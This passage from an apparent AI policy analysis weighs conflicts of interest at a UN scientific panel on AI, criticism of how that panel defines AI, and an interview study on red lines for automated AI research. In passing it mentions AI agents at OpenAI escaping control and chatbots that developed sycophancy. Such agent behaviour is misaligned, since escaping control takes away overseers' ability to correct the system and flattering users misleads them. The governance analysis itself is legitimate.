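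Government funding would also create a conflict of interest if those governments had to obey the ruling. In June, Bengio asked the Assembly to keep funding the Panel's in-person meetings. An adviser can reasonably make that request, but a certifier should not have to ask a country for money while deciding whether its companies must stop work. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled contributions, so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work. A treaty could go further and charge each party a fixed fee for several years in advance.

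### Bengio's posts and public warnings

Kahl reports that besides his posts at the Safety Report, the UN Panel and the EU's scientific panel, Bengio chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute and is on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. He may no longer head both the Safety Report and the UN Panel, which both assess AI for governments. His last documented term as chair of the Safety Report ended on 31 March 2026, the same month the UN Panel elected him, and Kahl found no renewal.

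In April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 non-competitive contract for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, to provide staff for the Safety Report. The Alignment Project later awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit he also founded, for a project he leads. In answer to a question in the House of Lords, the government said that the advisory board has no part in choosing grants and that the money goes to LawZero, not to him. It did not say what interests the board's members had declared or whether any had recused themselves.

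Kahl objects that each institution checks its own appointment of Bengio, but nobody has to check his appointments together. Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio. Kahl also suggests that institutions may choose Bengio partly because others already have. If so, his five appointments provide less independent evidence of his suitability than they seem to.

Bengio's public warnings are a bigger problem for certification. In July, as co-chair, he made a careful statement about the limits of the evidence, saying in a United Nations press release that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. But on 16 September, AFP (2026) ran an interview with him under the headline "We're losing control". The Panel's brief on the OpenAI incident, published five days later, took no position on whether people had lost control of the agents.

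The Panel's caution is the best evidence against the worry that Bengio dominates it. He is one of 40 members, and the Panel did not adopt his blunter language. Tucker and colleagues say they do not doubt the integrity of the Panel's prominent members, but they think the preliminary report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk resembles those members' research agendas.

However, a company that had just lost a ruling would care little about the other 39 and would quote the interview, just as a defendant would object to a judge who had discussed the case on television. Scientists should be free to warn the public, and Bengio's warnings may be right, but someone who wants to give warnings should probably not also chair the body that rules on whether they have come true.

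### Salvaggio's criticism of the Panel's definition of AI

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the Panel's bias begins with its definition of AI, which leaves out the people who build it. Salvaggio compares four official definitions.

| Definition | Where objectives come from | Whether autonomy is a design choice |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Yes, systems are "designed to operate" with it |
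| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit", with no mention of humans | No, systems just vary in it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit", with no mention of humans | Yes |
| UN Panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | No, systems just vary in it |

The Panel says that AI systems "perceive, learn and act" and learn from "experience represented by data". Salvaggio objects that this makes a model seem like an independent agent that came from nowhere. For example, the Panel writes that chatbots have "developed sycophancy". Salvaggio says companies strengthened that tendency through training and then released the product because their business depends on keeping users engaged. Governments without their own AI researchers might adopt the Panel's framing and overlook the companies responsible. Salvaggio also thinks that warnings about powerful machines are free advertising for the industry.

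Part of this is persuasive, especially the sycophancy example. But a definition of AI has to identify what counts as AI and need not assign blame, just as a definition of a car need not mention the manufacturer. Salvaggio also quotes the Panel as finding that the main drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions", so the preliminary report does address human choices. The Panel was more explicit in its September brief, which attributes the agents' goal-directed behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". That may have been a response to criticism like Salvaggio's.

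The wording of the definition could affect a ruling on research automation. Under a definition in which people set an agent's objectives, a company could argue that its staff carried out the research and used the agent as a tool. Wording in which the agent "perceives, learns and acts" makes it easier to argue that AI carried out the research. A treaty should therefore use its own definition instead of the Panel's.

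Salvaggio thinks the Panel's framing helps AI companies, while the American government thinks the UN wants to stifle them. These opposing criticisms suggest that no small change to the Panel's membership would satisfy everyone. They do not prove that the Panel is neutral, since each critic could be right about something different.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

Interviews that Field and colleagues published in 2026 suggest that AI researchers do not broadly agree on a trigger for research automation, which a certifier could otherwise appeal to when governments objected. Of the 25 participants, seven worked at frontier developers, four had left them, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or non-profits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group was divided on whether red lines were a good response.

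The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that, if crossed, "should trigger a big response by AI developers or governments". This definition is closer to a trigger than to the outright prohibition campaigners usually mean by the term, so the answers are quite relevant to a triggered treaty.

One of the three main problems participants raised was that a precise threshold tends to measure the wrong thing. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger of runaway improvement. Test scores have this weakness as measures of research automation.

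Another problem was enforcement. A researcher at a frontier developer expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some participants thought it would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. These worries seem too pessimistic for a treaty covering a handful of companies with very large data centres, but would be reasonable for one covering everyone who writes AI software.

The third was timing, since a line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. Another frontier researcher thought that reaching a threshold such as automated research might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Google's experience gives this view some support, since its research had not sped up significantly even after AI was writing most of its new code.

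One former frontier researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Treaty drafters face this trade-off when they choose between a simple rule and a panel with discretion. The rule will sometimes give a silly result, but nobody can change that result by lobbying. The panel could avoid such results if governments trusted it.

Participants also disagreed about what would count as a milestone. Their suggestions included 10,000 lines of correct code, a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, an AI that trains another model almost unaided, and the point at which people no longer understand how models work. One participant proposed a 40-hour time horizon on METR's test and thought it might be five doublings away. At four months per doubling, that would have meant spring 2027. But METR's central estimate was already 14.5 hours in February 2026, and at the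 same rate it would have passed 40 hours around August. METR's estimate was very uncertain, but the milestone may have been reached only a year after the interviews.

Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. A professor in China said that people there tended to think an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away. Field and colleagues consider such international comparisons speculative. If Chinese officials shared that scepticism, they might find a triggered treaty easy to sign, because they would not expect to have to comply soon.

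The study is better evidence of the arguments researchers make than of how many hold each view. The sample was not random, and ten participants were recruited through referrals or professional contacts. The first author alone developed the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts, including the one on red lines. Anthropic, which develops Claude, was among the companies whose staff took part. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the OpenAI agents' escape and Anthropic's announcement that it had met its own research threshold.

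Almost all participants favoured transparency measures, and five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. They wanted companies to report how far they had automated AI research and to reveal more about the models they use internally. Mandatory reports of this kind would give either panel much more information without requiring it to rule on anything. None of the 14 main interview questions was about who should decide whether a company had crossed a red line.
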